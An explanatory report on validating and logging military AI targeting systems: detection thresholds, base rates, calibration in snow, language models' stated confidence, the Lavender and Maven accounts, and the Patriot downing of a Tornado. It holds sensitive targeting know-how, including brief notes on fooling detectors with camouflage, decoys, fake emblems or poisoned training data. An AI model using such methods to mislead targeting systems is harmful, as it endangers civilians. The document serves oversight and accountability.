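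A detector calculates a raw number for each object. The more the object resembles the training examples labelled as military trucks, the higher the number. A fixed formula then converts it to a value between 0 and 1. This is commonly the sigmoid, 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z), where z is the raw number and e is about 2.718. A raw number of 0 becomes 0.50, 1.47 becomes 0.81 and 5 becomes 0.99.

The formula makes any number look like a probability, even one from a badly trained model. Training pushes scores towards 1 for examples labelled as trucks and towards 0 for everything else, so the scores can end up close to real probabilities on similar data. But they can only be as accurate as the labels, and some buses in version 3.2's training data were labelled as trucks.

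### Why the same threshold can be good or bad

The desert test included 500 military trucks and 1,000 civilian vehicles. At the 0.80 threshold, it gave these results:

| Measure | Formula | Desert test |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Military trucks flagged ÷ all military trucks | 450 ÷ 500 = 90% |
| False-positive rate | Civilian vehicles flagged ÷ all civilian vehicles | 20 ÷ 1,000 = 2% |
| Precision | Military trucks flagged ÷ all vehicles flagged | 450 ÷ 470 = 96% |

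An analyst looking at a flag needs the precision, because it tells them how often a flag is right. Unlike recall and the false-positive rate, precision depends on the share of military trucks in the traffic, also called the base rate:

precision = (recall × share) ÷ (recall × share + false-positive rate × (1 − share))

Suppose a drone films 1,000 vehicles, of which 100 are military trucks. The detector flags 90 of the trucks and 18 of the 900 civilian vehicles, so its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is 83%. If only 10 of the 1,000 vehicles are military trucks, the detector, working at the same rates, makes 9 correct flags and about 20 wrong ones. Its precision drops to 31% because there are fewer trucks to find and more civilian vehicles to flag by mistake.

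The unit might lower the threshold to 0.60 to miss fewer trucks. In the desert test, that raised recall to 96% and the false-positive rate to 6%.

| Threshold | Military trucks per 1,000 vehicles | Right flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 100 | 90 | 18 | 83% |
| 0.80 | 10 | 9 | About 20 | 31% |
| 0.60 | 100 | 96 | 54 | 64% |
| 0.60 | 10 | About 10 | About 59 | 14% |

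Even these percentages make the lower threshold look better than it is. With 100 military trucks in the traffic, lowering the threshold reduces the share of flags that are military trucks from 83% to 64%, but only 6 of the 42 flags it adds are military trucks. With 10 military trucks in the traffic, the unit gets about 66 extra wrong flags for each extra truck it finds.

A threshold therefore means little without the expected share of real targets in the area. A unit will rarely know that share exactly, but a rough estimate is enough to distinguish a supply road, where one vehicle in 10 may be military, from a town, where one in 100 may be.

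All of this assumes that the desert error rates also apply in snow, and the inquiry found that they didn't. If 50 of the 1,000 vehicles in the town were buses, the 22% winter error rate for buses would produce 11 wrong flags from buses alone, compared with 8 correct ones from 10 trucks.

In video, the detector scores the same vehicle in many frames. If one frame above 0.80 is enough to flag a vehicle, a civilian van could be wrongly flagged in any of them. With a 2% chance per frame and independent frames, the chance over 10 frames would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. Neighbouring frames look much alike, so the true figure would be lower. The record should state how many frames a flag requires, and the test should have used the same rule.

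### Calibration and what 0.81 was worth

To check calibration, testers sort outputs into bands by score and count how many in each band were right. Here are the desert results for version 3.2, with an extra column for a place where only one vehicle in 100 is military:

| Score | Average score | Military trucks | Civilian vehicles | Share military in the test | Share military where 1 in 100 is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
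| 0.90 to 1.00 | 0.97 | 400 | 10 | 98% | 45% |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | 0.85 | 50 | 10 | 83% | 9% |
| 0.60 to 0.80 | 0.70 | 30 | 40 | 43% | 1.5% |
| Below 0.60 | 0.03 | 20 | 940 | 2% | Under 0.1% |

In the test, scores above 0.80 were well calibrated, but scores between 0.60 and 0.80 were far too high. Vehicles in that range had an average score of 0.70, yet only 43% of them were military. A unit that lowered its threshold to 0.60 would be relying on those scores.

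Testers often reduce such a table to one number, the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between score and observed accuracy, weighted by the number of outputs in each band. Here it is only 0.02, because most of the vehicles were easy cases with very low scores. A trail that kept only this average would not show the gap of 0.27 in the band just below the detector's threshold. *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) reports an error of 0.034 for a company's text classifier, and rightly treats the results for each band as part of the evidence.

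The last column shows that a detector that is well calibrated in a test doesn't stay so in a place with a different share of targets. In the desert test, a vehicle scoring between 0.80 and 0.90 had an 83% chance of being military, or odds of 5 to 1. The test had one military truck for every two civilian vehicles, while the town has one for every 99. The odds therefore shrink by a factor of 49.5, to about 1 to 10, or a 9% chance. An analyst in the town who read 0.81 as an 81% chance would overestimate the true chance roughly ninefold, even if the snow had no effect on the detector.

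That correction works only if the detector scores trucks and civilian vehicles as it did in the test. Snow changes the images themselves, and no simple adjustment is available for that. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) tested image classifiers on increasingly corrupted pictures. Calibration generally got worse as the corruption increased. Good calibration on clean pictures was a poor guide to calibration on corrupted ones, and adjusting the scores with clean data didn't solve the problem. Averaging several separately trained models helped most, though a drone's chip may not have room for several. The experiment is old and used artificial corruption, so its numbers are a weak guide to how a current detector would perform in real snow, but it does show that a model won't necessarily give low scores to unfamiliar images.

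### Confidence that language models state in words

While a language model writes, it calculates a probability for each possible next word. This can differ from the probability that a claim is true. For example, if "truck" and "lorry" fit equally well, the model divides the probability between them, so each word gets a lower probability even though both describe the same vehicle.

A model can also state its confidence in its answer, as in "I am 90% confident." It generates that sentence in the same way as the rest of the answer, and the 90% may not be based on any count of past successes. Xiong, Hu and colleagues found in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2024) that models tended to overstate their confidence. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that the stated confidence of several chat models was still often better calibrated than their word probabilities.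 Both studies tested models that are now several generations old. A military that wants to use stated confidence has to test its own model by asking it many questions with known answers and counting how often the answers it gives with "90%" confidence are correct.

Words such as "likely" are harder still to check. The US intelligence agencies' analytic standard defines "likely" as a probability of 55% to 80%, but a language model may use the word more loosely, and a reader trained on the standard wouldn't notice. The log should therefore keep the model's exact wording and the prompt that elicited it. If the targeting platform converts "highly likely" into 0.9 and compares that with a threshold, the manifest should also include the conversion rule.

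Some outputs can't be checked in this way. In *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College monograph, Pfaff (2026) points out that people can compare a classifier's "tank" label with the sensor data, but often have nothing to compare with a generated plan or an assessment of enemy intent. Pfaff thinks calibration helps least with these outputs, because a failed plan may still have been the best one available. An army also can't count how often rejected plans would have worked. Narrow predictions are easier to check. For example, an army can count how often convoys crossed a bridge by noon when a model gave that a 70% chance.

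### How a displayed score affects judgement

A score can change how carefully someone looks at the picture beside it. In a question-and-answer document on Israel's digital tools in Gaza, Human Rights Watch (2024) warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. It cites studies finding that people check automated outputs less and even rely on them despite contradictory information. Nadibaidze and colleagues object to the word "support" in "decision-support system" for a similar reason: it implies that the software improves a person's judgement, when it may weaken it.

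Showing the score could help people know when to be careful. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy tested this in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2020), where participants predicted people's incomes with a model's help. Participants who saw the model's confidence followed it more when it was high and less when it was low. But their final decisions were no more accurate, partly because they had little knowledge to add where the model was weak. An analyst with live video may have more to add, but may have only seconds to do so.

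How analysts interpret the score also matters. In the snowy town, the analyst saw a box marked "military truck 0.81". The label "expected here: about 3 in 10 flags correct" would have been far more useful, but a unit can show that only if it has estimated what share of the vehicles there are military. The trail should keep a screenshot or the display settings, because an inquiry can't judge an analyst's trust in a number without knowing how it appeared.

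### Choosing a threshold

If scores are calibrated for the place of use, the threshold follows from the costs of the two errors:

threshold = cost of a wrong flag ÷ (cost of a wrong flag + cost of a missed truck)

If a wrong flag is four times as bad as a missed truck, the threshold is 4 ÷ 5, or 0.80. If it is 19 times as bad, the threshold is 0.95. In the town, only 45% of even those vehicles scoring above 0.90 would be military, well short of 80%. By this standard, the unit could use a flag there as a reason to look again, but not to treat the vehicle as a target.

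A unit that acts on scores above 0.80 has accepted some trade-off, even if nobody wrote it down. People may reasonably object to putting a ratio on lives, since the law doesn't supply one and the danger from a missed truck depends on what it is carrying. But recording the ratio at least allows others to challenge it.

The harm from a wrong flag also depends on what happens next. It wastes a few minutes if an analyst then checks the vehicle with another sensor, but people may die if the flag leads almost directly to a strike. The truck detector's unit waived its second-analyst check on 13 January, which made a wrong flag more dangerous, but left the threshold at 0.80. A waiver like that should prompt someone to reconsider the threshold.

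A system can also have a middle category. Chandrasekaran's classifier answers yes, no or "to be decided", on the reasoning that acting on an uncertain case can do more harm than sending a clear case for review. For the detector, the unit could mark vehicles scoring between 0.80 and 0.95 "check with second sensor" and let only those scoring higher go forward for possible nomination. This helps only if the unit has people to do the checking. In the town, almost all the vehicles marked for checking would be civilian, and analysts who see one false alarm after another may stop looking carefully.

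The commander responsible for the attacks should set the threshold. Developers can supply the error rates at each threshold, and intelligence staff can estimate the share of military vehicles, but neither can decide how many missed trucks are worth one wrong flag. Chandrasekaran likewise keeps thresholds outside the model and records them as policy, so that users can change them without retraining. This is useful, but it also makes it easy for someone on a night shift to lower a threshold unnoticed. Lowering a threshold should therefore need approval from someone who isn't under pressure to produce targets. Raising one needs to be recorded too, because missed trucks can get soldiers killed.

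### What to log

The manifest gives the threshold but not the reasons for it, so a separate record should explain the choice:

| Field | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.80 for "military truck"; one frame is enough | States the full rule |
| In force | From 9 January 2026, 15:30 UTC, with no end date | Shows whether it applied at the time of a strike |
| Test basis | File 3.2-V: recall 90%, false-positive rate 2%, desert, daylight | Shows where the error rates came from |
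| Expected share of military vehicles | 10%, intelligence estimate for the supply road | Lets a reviewer recalculate the precision |
| Expected precision | 83% | States what the approver thought a flag was worth |
| Reason | A wrong flag judged four times as costly as a missed truck | Makes the trade-off open to challenge |
| Requested and approved by | Operations officer; battalion commander | Identifies who answers for the choice |
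| Shown to the analyst | Box, label and score to two decimals; no precision or test conditions | Shows what the analyst could have known |

With this record, the mistake is easy to find. The 10% estimate was for a supply road outside the town, and nobody revised it when the drone began filming the streets, where the share was about 1%. The best estimate of precision there would have been 31%, before allowing for snow. If the record had contained only "0.80", a reviewer might have concluded that the unit had been fairly cautious.

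The log should also keep the scores of vehicles that the detector didn't show. With all the scores, a reviewer can work out what the analyst would have seen at a threshold of 0.60 or 0.90, and can notice a sudden change in the share of vehicles flagged. Chandrasekaran's design stores the model version, all the probabilities, the threshold and the final outcome for each case, which allows the same reconstruction.

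### Lavender and the movable cut-off

The best-known reports of a movable threshold in war concern Israel's Lavender system. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call archived by the AI Incident Database, relies mainly on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said the system rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, and that a high enough rating made a person a potential target.

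Human Rights Watch describes the probable method, based on a 2023 presentation by the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. The method, called positive-unlabelled learning, starts with people already believed to be militants and searches everyone else's data for similar features. Because the other people have no confirmed labels, no one can directly measure from the training data how often the system mistakes a civilian for a militant. The computer scientist Rainer Rehak explains in the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026) that the rating measures how statistically similar a person is to the starting group. There is no public evidence that anyone calibrated the rating, so a rating of 90 can't be read as a 90% chance that the person is a militant.

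According to Abraham's sources, about two weeks into the war intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected. They found Lavender 90% accurate in identifying a link to Hamas, and the army then approved its sweeping use. Because the sample came from people already selected, the 90% is a precision figure for the cut-off then in force. It doesn't measure how many militants the system missed, or how accurate it would be at a lower cut-off.

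The officers said that the cut-off moved. One, identified as B., said that they were under constant pressure to produce more targets, and that on days without enough "we attacked at a lower threshold". He said the system generated 37,000 potential targets at its peak, and that it began to select police officers and civil defence workers when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly. If 90% of targets had still been correct at the peak, about 3,700 of the 37,000 would have been wrong. That is under 0.2% of Gaza's 2.3 million people, so a false-positive rate can look tiny even when one target in ten is wrong. The true number was probably higher if the cut-off was lower by then, because lowering a cut-off generally adds the least certain cases.

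The 90% figure may also overstate the share of lawful targets. The staff were reportedly checking for affiliation with Hamas, which also runs civilian services. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included civil defence workers. If the staff used a similarly loose definition, they could have counted a civilian as a correct result.

B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly confirming that it was a man, and that fuller checks had stopped once the system seemed right most of the time. Two sources said that in the first weeks the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. If so, one wrong rating could lead to many deaths, which was a reason to raise the cut-off on a day without targets.

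The IDF, Israel's armed forces, denies much of this. It told the Guardian that it doesn't use an AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether someone is one. It called the software "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources" and said it was not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and it said it assesses expected civilian harm for each strike.

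Some of the disagreement may come from the difference between rules and practice, since officers can ignore a directive. The denial of any predictive system is harder to accept. Human Rights Watch reports that the Unit 8200 presentation described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", first used in Gaza in 2021. According to Abraham, the same unit's AI chief said in a 2023 lecture, "We rank the results and determine the threshold". Human Rights Watch believes the tool was Lavender or something built on the same technology, but couldn't document when or where the army used it.

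Later accounts add limited independent confirmation. Rehak and the legal scholar Taylor Kate Woodcock argue that the system leads to systematic violations of international law, but they draw partly on the same journalism. *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film* (Balmer, 2026) reports new anonymous testimony about AI-assisted targeting with data from hacked phones. However, Abraham co-directed the film it covers, and the report does not mention Lavender or any ratings.

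Nobody outside the Israeli military has been able to verify the 90% figure, the exact sample size or the definition the checkers used. The cut-offs are also unknown, as are the dates they changed and who approved the changes. If the army kept a dated threshold log and the results of the manual check, it could show whether B. was right about the days without targets.

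## Validating the model for the place where it will be used

The truck detector's test report gave one error rate, measured only in the desert. Adding winter images to the test would have helped only if the developers had reported the winter results separately.

Suppose another company tests its detector on 900 desert images and 100 snow images. The detector is right on 855 of the desert images (95%) and 40 of the snow images (40%), so its overall accuracy is 89.5%. A buyer who sees only the overall figure would expect a fairly reliable detector, but it would be wrong more often than right for a unit fighting in snow.

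The overall score depends heavily on the mix of test images. With 500 images of each kind, the same detector would score 67.5%. If it had failed on every snow image, it would still have scored 85.5% on the original test. A unit can therefore learn little from a good average unless the test images resemble what its own drones will film.

### How far accuracy can fall

*How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (Mahin, Das and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors in fog, rain and snow and at night after training them only on clear daytime driving scenes. The main measure, mean average precision, combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its boxes are right. The scores, averaged over cars, buses, trucks and people, barely changed in fog but fell by 16% to 24% in snow and by 50% to 63% at night.

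The snow average hid large differences between vehicle types. Scores fell by less than 1% for cars, but by 24% to 40% for trucks and 45% to 66% for buses. Only 68 of the roughly 3,400 labelled objects in the snow images were buses, so their drop would hardly have shown in an average over all objects. The small number also makes the bus result uncertain, and the night result for trucks is based on only 22 trucks. The clear images came from a different collection than the bad-weather ones, so differences in cameras or streets may explain part of the drop.

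Models that identify vehicles in radar images can rely on the background. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) describes an experiment on a dataset of 40 civilian vehicle types. With the vehicle removed from the image, a model still identified the right type 63.3% of the time, compared with about 2.5% for random guessing, because it had learned which backgrounds went with which vehicles. In tests on different scenes, removing the background raised accuracy by 8 percentage points.

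Models score about 99% on MSTAR, an older benchmark for recognising vehicles by radar. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), which introduced the newer dataset, points out that the MSTAR images all come from a flat grass scene where targets and backgrounds are correlated, so models may get some of that accuracy from the background instead of the vehicle. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, accuracy depended on how close the test viewing angle was to the nearest training angle, and the number of training angles made no difference. A test report should therefore give the sensor's viewing angle as well as the weather.

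The model that performs best in a familiar place may not perform best elsewhere. *SULAND_v2* (Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues, 2026) compared 35 versions of landmine detectors on images from Italy, like those used in training, and on new images from the United States. The top score was 0.908 on the Italian images and 0.799 on the US images. A different model came first on the US images, and it still missed about a third of the mines there.

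A model can also score poorly because of errors in the test data. In the original dataset, the labels for the two types of mine were swapped in the American images. Correcting them raised the average score of one family of detectors on those images by about 25 points, with no change to the detectors. Before concluding that a model fails in a new place, testers should check a sample of the labels by hand.

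### Maven outside the desert

The best-known accuracy figures for a military detector date from 2024. The Kyiv Independent's *Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields* cites Bloomberg's reporting that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, falling to 30% in snow.

Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a book about Maven, told The Wire China that the algorithms became good enough in the desert, but accuracy fell to 30% or lower in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green. In Ukraine, she said, detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. The algorithms couldn't recognise objects in snow, and they couldn't tell an intact tank from one that had lost its turret, so they were no use for assessing damage after a strike.

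The Americans then collected satellite images of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv and had the suppliers retrain the algorithms, and scores began to recover. In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson describes retraining "overnight", though she told The Wire China that the recovery took time. Both accounts are plausible, since one training run can be quick even if collecting and labelling enough images is slow. But a model retrained overnight has had little testing, and retraining for snow can introduce new mistakes, as the truck detector shows.

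Less is known about Maven's accuracy today. Manson says newer algorithms have recognised Chinese destroyers in a demonstration, but that overall accuracy at sea is still lower than anyone would want. A drop of spray on the lens can interrupt tracking on a vessel with one camera. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which runs part of Maven, has introduced formal evaluation criteria and a standard model card, a short document that describes a model. MeriTalk's *NGA expands Maven AI system in year of AI, Whitworth says* reports that the agency has accredited two models, one of them within Maven.

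No newer figure for snow appears to be public. The 30% figure and the news that Maven's developers retrained it are therefore poor guides to how it performs now. An investigator would need the test report for the version that ran, including the number of images and the conditions in which the sensor recorded them.

### Describing the conditions and choosing test cases

Validation starts with a written description of where and how the unit will use the model. For the snowy town, it might read: "Snow on roofs and roads, flat daylight, drone at 1,000 metres with camera type C, streets with parked vans and buses, about one vehicle in 100 military, enemy known to use winter camouflage." The unit has to supply most of this, but the developer can add conditions the unit might not think of, such as a steep camera angle.

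The description should include any civilians, because their presence affects how good the model has to be. Manson told Bateman that US planners expect to accept more risk from algorithms in a war in the Pacific than in a city. They argue that commercial ships would have had time to leave the area, so most of what remained would be hostile. An error rate that a commander accepts in an empty stretch of sea could be indefensible for the same model in a town.

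Nobody can test a model in every combination of conditions. Four kinds of terrain, four kinds of weather, three light levels, three altitudes and two cameras make 288 combinations, and testing 300 vehicles in each would require 86,400 vehicles. The developers have to choose the combinations that the unit is most likely to meet and those in which a mistake would do most harm, and admit that they haven't tested the rest.

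For each chosen condition, testers need images from places and days not used in training. Holding back some frames from a training flight isn't enough, because the frames used for training will show the same street in the same light. Lekhak and colleagues cite an earlier landmine study in which accuracy was 99.3% on a partly withheld test set and 71.5% on a completely withheld one.

Developers can also spoil a good test by using it too often. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) warn in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that repeatedly tuning a model for one test environment can make it worse in others, including ones it was trained on. If the truck detector's developers adjusted it after each desert test until it passed, the final score would overstate how well it works even in the desert. Someone else should keep a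 final set of test images that the developers never see, and the report should state how many versions of the model have been tested on them.

### How many tests are enough

Suppose testers show the detector 60 civilian vehicles in snow and it flags none of them. They haven't shown that it never makes mistakes. If the true error rate is p, the chance of no errors in n independent tests is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

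A detector that wrongly flags 5% of civilian vehicles would make no errors in 60 tests about 4.6% of the time (0.95⁶⁰). The usual standard of 95% confidence rules out an error rate only if it would produce that result less than 5% of the time, so the true rate could still be almost 5%.

To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, the testers need 0.99ⁿ to be no more than 0.05, which takes 299 tests without an error. When no errors occur, the upper limit on the rate is approximately three divided by the number of tests, so 60 tests give a limit of 5% and 300 give 1%. If one error occurs, they need about 473 tests in total to support the same claim.

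These numbers apply separately to each condition and each type of object, so three hundred error-free results on cars in the desert are no evidence of how the model will perform on buses in snow.

Small tests are much better at exposing a serious fault than at ruling one out. Version 3.2 of the truck detector wrongly flags 22% of buses in snow, so the chance of it making no errors on 20 such buses is 0.78²⁰, or 0.7%. The unit could have filmed 20 local buses in a day, and doing so would almost certainly have exposed the problem.

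**Test results may not be independent.** The calculation assumes that one result doesn't help predict the next. But a detector that gets one frame of a parked van right will probably get the next 59 right too, so those 60 frames are closer to one test than to 60. Results for different vehicles filmed on the same morning can also be related, because the footage may share the same light, snow depth and dirty lens.

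Statisticians roughly correct for this by dividing the number of frames by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of frames of each vehicle and r is the correlation between results within a vehicle. If testers film 30 frames of each of 10 vehicles and the correlation is 0.5, the 300 frames are worth about 300 ÷ 15.5, or 19 independent tests. If the model makes no errors in those frames, its true error rate could still be about 15%, whereas treating every frame as independent would suggest 1%. The test report should therefore give the number of vehicles, places and days as well as the number of frames.

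Even independent tests show only how the model performs on vehicles like those tested. If the testers choose 300 civilian cars because they are easy to find, the result doesn't cover ambulances or snowploughs.

### Civilian vehicles, camouflage and decoys

A test for the snowy town should contain many more civilian vehicles than military ones. It should especially include civilian vehicles that look military from above, such as buses, fire engines, tractors, covered lorries and aid convoys. Intelligence staff or local officers can list which vehicles use the roads. The testers should then count errors for each type of vehicle, which would have exposed the bus problem in the desert test.

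An enemy will also try to make the detector fail. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 360 images of 15 types of uncamouflaged military vehicle. It scored 86.6 out of 100 on similar images and 56.8 on images of camouflaged vehicles. Most of the camouflaged vehicles were still plainly visible because the photographs were close-ups from the ground. The detector mainly had trouble telling similar types apart once branches or nets had broken up their outlines. Drone images might cause different problems.

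Decoys need their own test cases. An inflatable truck may fool the detector and the analyst equally, and if it looks exactly like a truck on camera, the detector has, strictly speaking, worked correctly. The test should check whether the whole system recognizes the decoy, for example because an infrared camera shows no engine heat. A missed decoy can also endanger civilians, since an enemy can put one next to a house.

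### Testing recognition of protected emblems

The red cross, red crescent and red crystal mark people and objects that the Geneva Conventions protect, and intentionally attacking them is a war crime. Yet *A Feasible Precaution Ignored*, published by Just Security, reports that the Pentagon has no specific requirement that targeting algorithms recognise aid workers or other humanitarian actors. It argues that military training data is mostly combat footage, so models may treat the emblems as background.

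It proposes a pass-or-fail test in which testers would give the system scenes with a protected emblem, and the system would fail if it recommended a strike. Before deployment, regional commanders would also have to certify that the system had passed validation for the local aid organisations and civilian conditions. The ICRC would set up a group to agree standards for training data. The proposal is easy to check, and it addresses a source of confusion, because aid workers often travel in convoys and armoured vehicles as soldiers do.

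One objection is that an enemy could paint a red cross on an army truck to hide it from the software, or plant false examples in the training data. The article replies that such abuse is illegal and doesn't release the other side from its duty to protect civilians. That is legally correct, but a commander still has to decide what to do about the truck. As a reasonable compromise, the system could withhold its recommendation, alert an analyst to the emblem and record both steps.

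Many aid organisations use their own logos, which are harder to test for because there are so many. The World Central Kitchen convoy that Israeli forces struck in April 2024 was visibly marked, but a test limited to the three protected emblems (the red cross, crescent and crystal) would not have covered the charity's logo. Testers could add the logos of organisations working in the area, provided that someone keeps the list current.

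Snow can cover an emblem on a roof, and a painted sign may not show up in infrared. Most civilians carry no emblem at all. The article also describes the 2021 US drone strike in Kabul that killed an aid worker and nine other civilians after he loaded water jugs into his car. It suggests that an algorithm may have mistaken the loading for preparation of a car bomb, but says outsiders can't know. If the car had no emblem, the proposed test would not have helped. Analysts may also start to read "no emblem found" as a sign that a vehicle is military, so the screen should not present that message as clearance to strike.

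### The Patriot and the Tornado

On 23 March 2003, a US Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base from Iraq, killing both crew members. The Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The computer used programmed criteria, not a trained model, but testing a system for the place where it will be used is meant to catch this kind of failure.

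The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British board of inquiry's findings. The Patriot identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to an electronic "friend or foe" signal. Its criteria were "very broad" because they were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The Tornado met them as it began its descent. The board concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

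The Tornado also didn't reply to the signal, most likely because of a power failure that the cockpit instruments didn't show. US Central Command's investigation, reported in *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), attributed the misidentification to this fault and found that the battery's crew had followed procedures. The British board agreed that a reply would have prevented the attack, but also listed the broad criteria as a contributory factor. The two findings are compatible, because transponders sometimes fail and a system for use near a busy air base has to handle such failures.

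The Patriot worked as specified, so a test against the specification would have found nothing wrong. Flying a friendly aircraft with its transponder off along the published approach to the base would probably have exposed the problem, because the Tornado was following the published speed and height procedures.

The board's other findings show why a test should include the operators. Patriot crews were trained to react quickly and to trust the system. This crew had about a minute to decide, and its training had focused on generic threats rather than on those specific to Iraq or on spotting false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The crew also lacked a full picture of the airspace because the battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. A trial with a fully equipped, unhurried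 crew would not have revealed these problems.

For the truck detector, testers should give analysts the same screen, workload and time per flag that they will have in the town. They can then compare how well the analysts do with and without the detector. Maven's developers struggled to judge whether their algorithms were better or worse than people because, Manson says, they had no baseline for human performance.

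The pace of the test also matters. GZERO Media (2026), drawing on Manson's reporting, puts Maven's capacity at about 1,000 targets a day before language models were added and 5,000 afterwards. A trial at 1,000 targets a day wouldn't show how many mistakes people catch at 5,000.

### Reporting each condition separately

The table shows how a report on version 3.2 might look after the inquiry's winter test. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals for the true rates, assuming that the vehicles are independent.

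| Condition | Military trucks found | Buses wrongly flagged | Other civilian vehicles wrongly flagged | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert, daylight | 450 of 500: 90% (87–92%) | 10 of 40: 25% (13–41%) | 10 of 960: 1% (0.5–1.9%) | Supported where there are no buses |
| Snow, daylight | 160 of 200: 80% (74–85%) | 22 of 100: 22% (14–31%) | Not tested | Unsupported |
| Any terrain, night | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Unsupported |
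| Camouflaged trucks | Not tested | Does not apply | Does not apply | Unsupported |
| Analysts using the detector at normal pace | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Unsupported |

The pass marks should be set before anyone sees the results, or the developers may be tempted to call whatever they got acceptable. Here the unit might have required the detector to find at least 85% of trucks and wrongly flag no more than 2% of any type of civilian vehicle. Version 3.2 would then have failed on buses even in the desert, despite its 2% average. The report should also give calibration results for each condition.

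"Unsupported" means the tests give no good reason to rely on the model in that condition. A commander may still decide to use it there with extra checks, for instance if there would otherwise be no warning of an attack. That decision should be deliberate and recorded with the name of the person who made it, and the analyst should know about it. The ground station already has a clock and the drone's position, so the software could at least display "not validated at night" after sunset. Snow is harder to recognise automatically, so the unit may have to set that warning by hand.

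### What simulated data can and can't replace

Developers may not be able to get images of the right town in snow, with the right trucks, before a deployment. They can instead edit real images or build artificial ones. Stein and colleagues used an image-editing model to add camouflage to photographs of uncamouflaged vehicles. When these edited images made up a quarter of the training images, the detector's score on real camouflaged vehicles rose from 56.8 to 69.9. Drawing black bars across the vehicles instead raised the score from 56.8 to 62.6, so almost half of the gain came from training on partly hidden objects.

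The artificial images raised the score by 20 points against foliage but lowered it from 75.4 to 70.9 against multi-spectral camouflage, which is designed to hide a vehicle from several kinds of sensor. The drop was probably because the editing model had seen few examples of such camouflage. Training the editing model further on 14 pairs of images, each with a real photograph of it, helped to reverse the drop. The test set had only 303 camouflaged images, and the experiment used only one detector, so other detectors might benefit less.

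Radar is especially difficult to simulate. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (2025) explains that simulators simplify the physics, and that models trained on their output don't generalise well to real measurements. It proposes combining two simulators based on different principles, because the mixture may cover more of what a real radar records.

Simulated images are more useful for training a model than for proving that it works. If the truck detector fails on desert images with snow painted on, developers have found a problem with little effort and should investigate it, but a pass shows only that the detector can handle painted snow. Real snow also changes the light, hides wheels and road edges, and sticks to the lens. The report should label every simulated result and compare simulated with real results for at least one condition where both exist. If the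 simulator reproduces desert rain poorly, there is little reason to trust its simulated snow.

### When there is no time for a full test

The strongest argument against local validation is that a war may not leave time for it. During the invasion in February 2022, the Americans helping Ukraine had a poor detector, and waiting for a thorough winter trial would also have carried risks. But Manson points out that an army which counts on AI to act faster in the opening days of a war needs algorithms that already suit the terrain and the enemy's weapons. Toh and Ayoub (2026) note in *The Business of Military AI* that autonomous drones sent to Ukraine by American start-ups proved error-prone and that fairly basic jamming easily defeated them.

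A short local test is often possible. Before relying on the truck detector, the unit could spend a day filming 60 known civilian vehicles, including 20 buses, and any of its own military trucks nearby. Even if the detector made no errors on the civilian vehicles, its error rate on such vehicles could still be as high as 5%, and perhaps higher if all the filming took place on one street. The test would therefore be too weak to justify treating a flagged vehicle as a target, but good enough to decide whether the detector is worth an analyst's attention.

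If even that is impossible, the unit can limit what the detector does. It could use the flags only to decide where to look, require a second sensor and set a deadline for completing the missing test. The record should list the missing test as it would a waived guardrail, with a named approver, a reason and an expiry date.

Weapons that the Pentagon buys quickly may also escape independent scrutiny. Its "middle tier" pathway skips some of the usual steps to field new equipment faster. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the Pentagon's independent test office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 such efforts. Congress had given the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them.

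### The cuts to the Pentagon's test office

On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the test office, formally the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), to shrink to 30 civilian and 15 military posts. The official reason, given in his Department of Defense memo *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), was that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that didn't help the department deploy the best systems quickly. Hegseth estimated savings of more than $300 million a year and promised that the office would continue to meet its legal duties.

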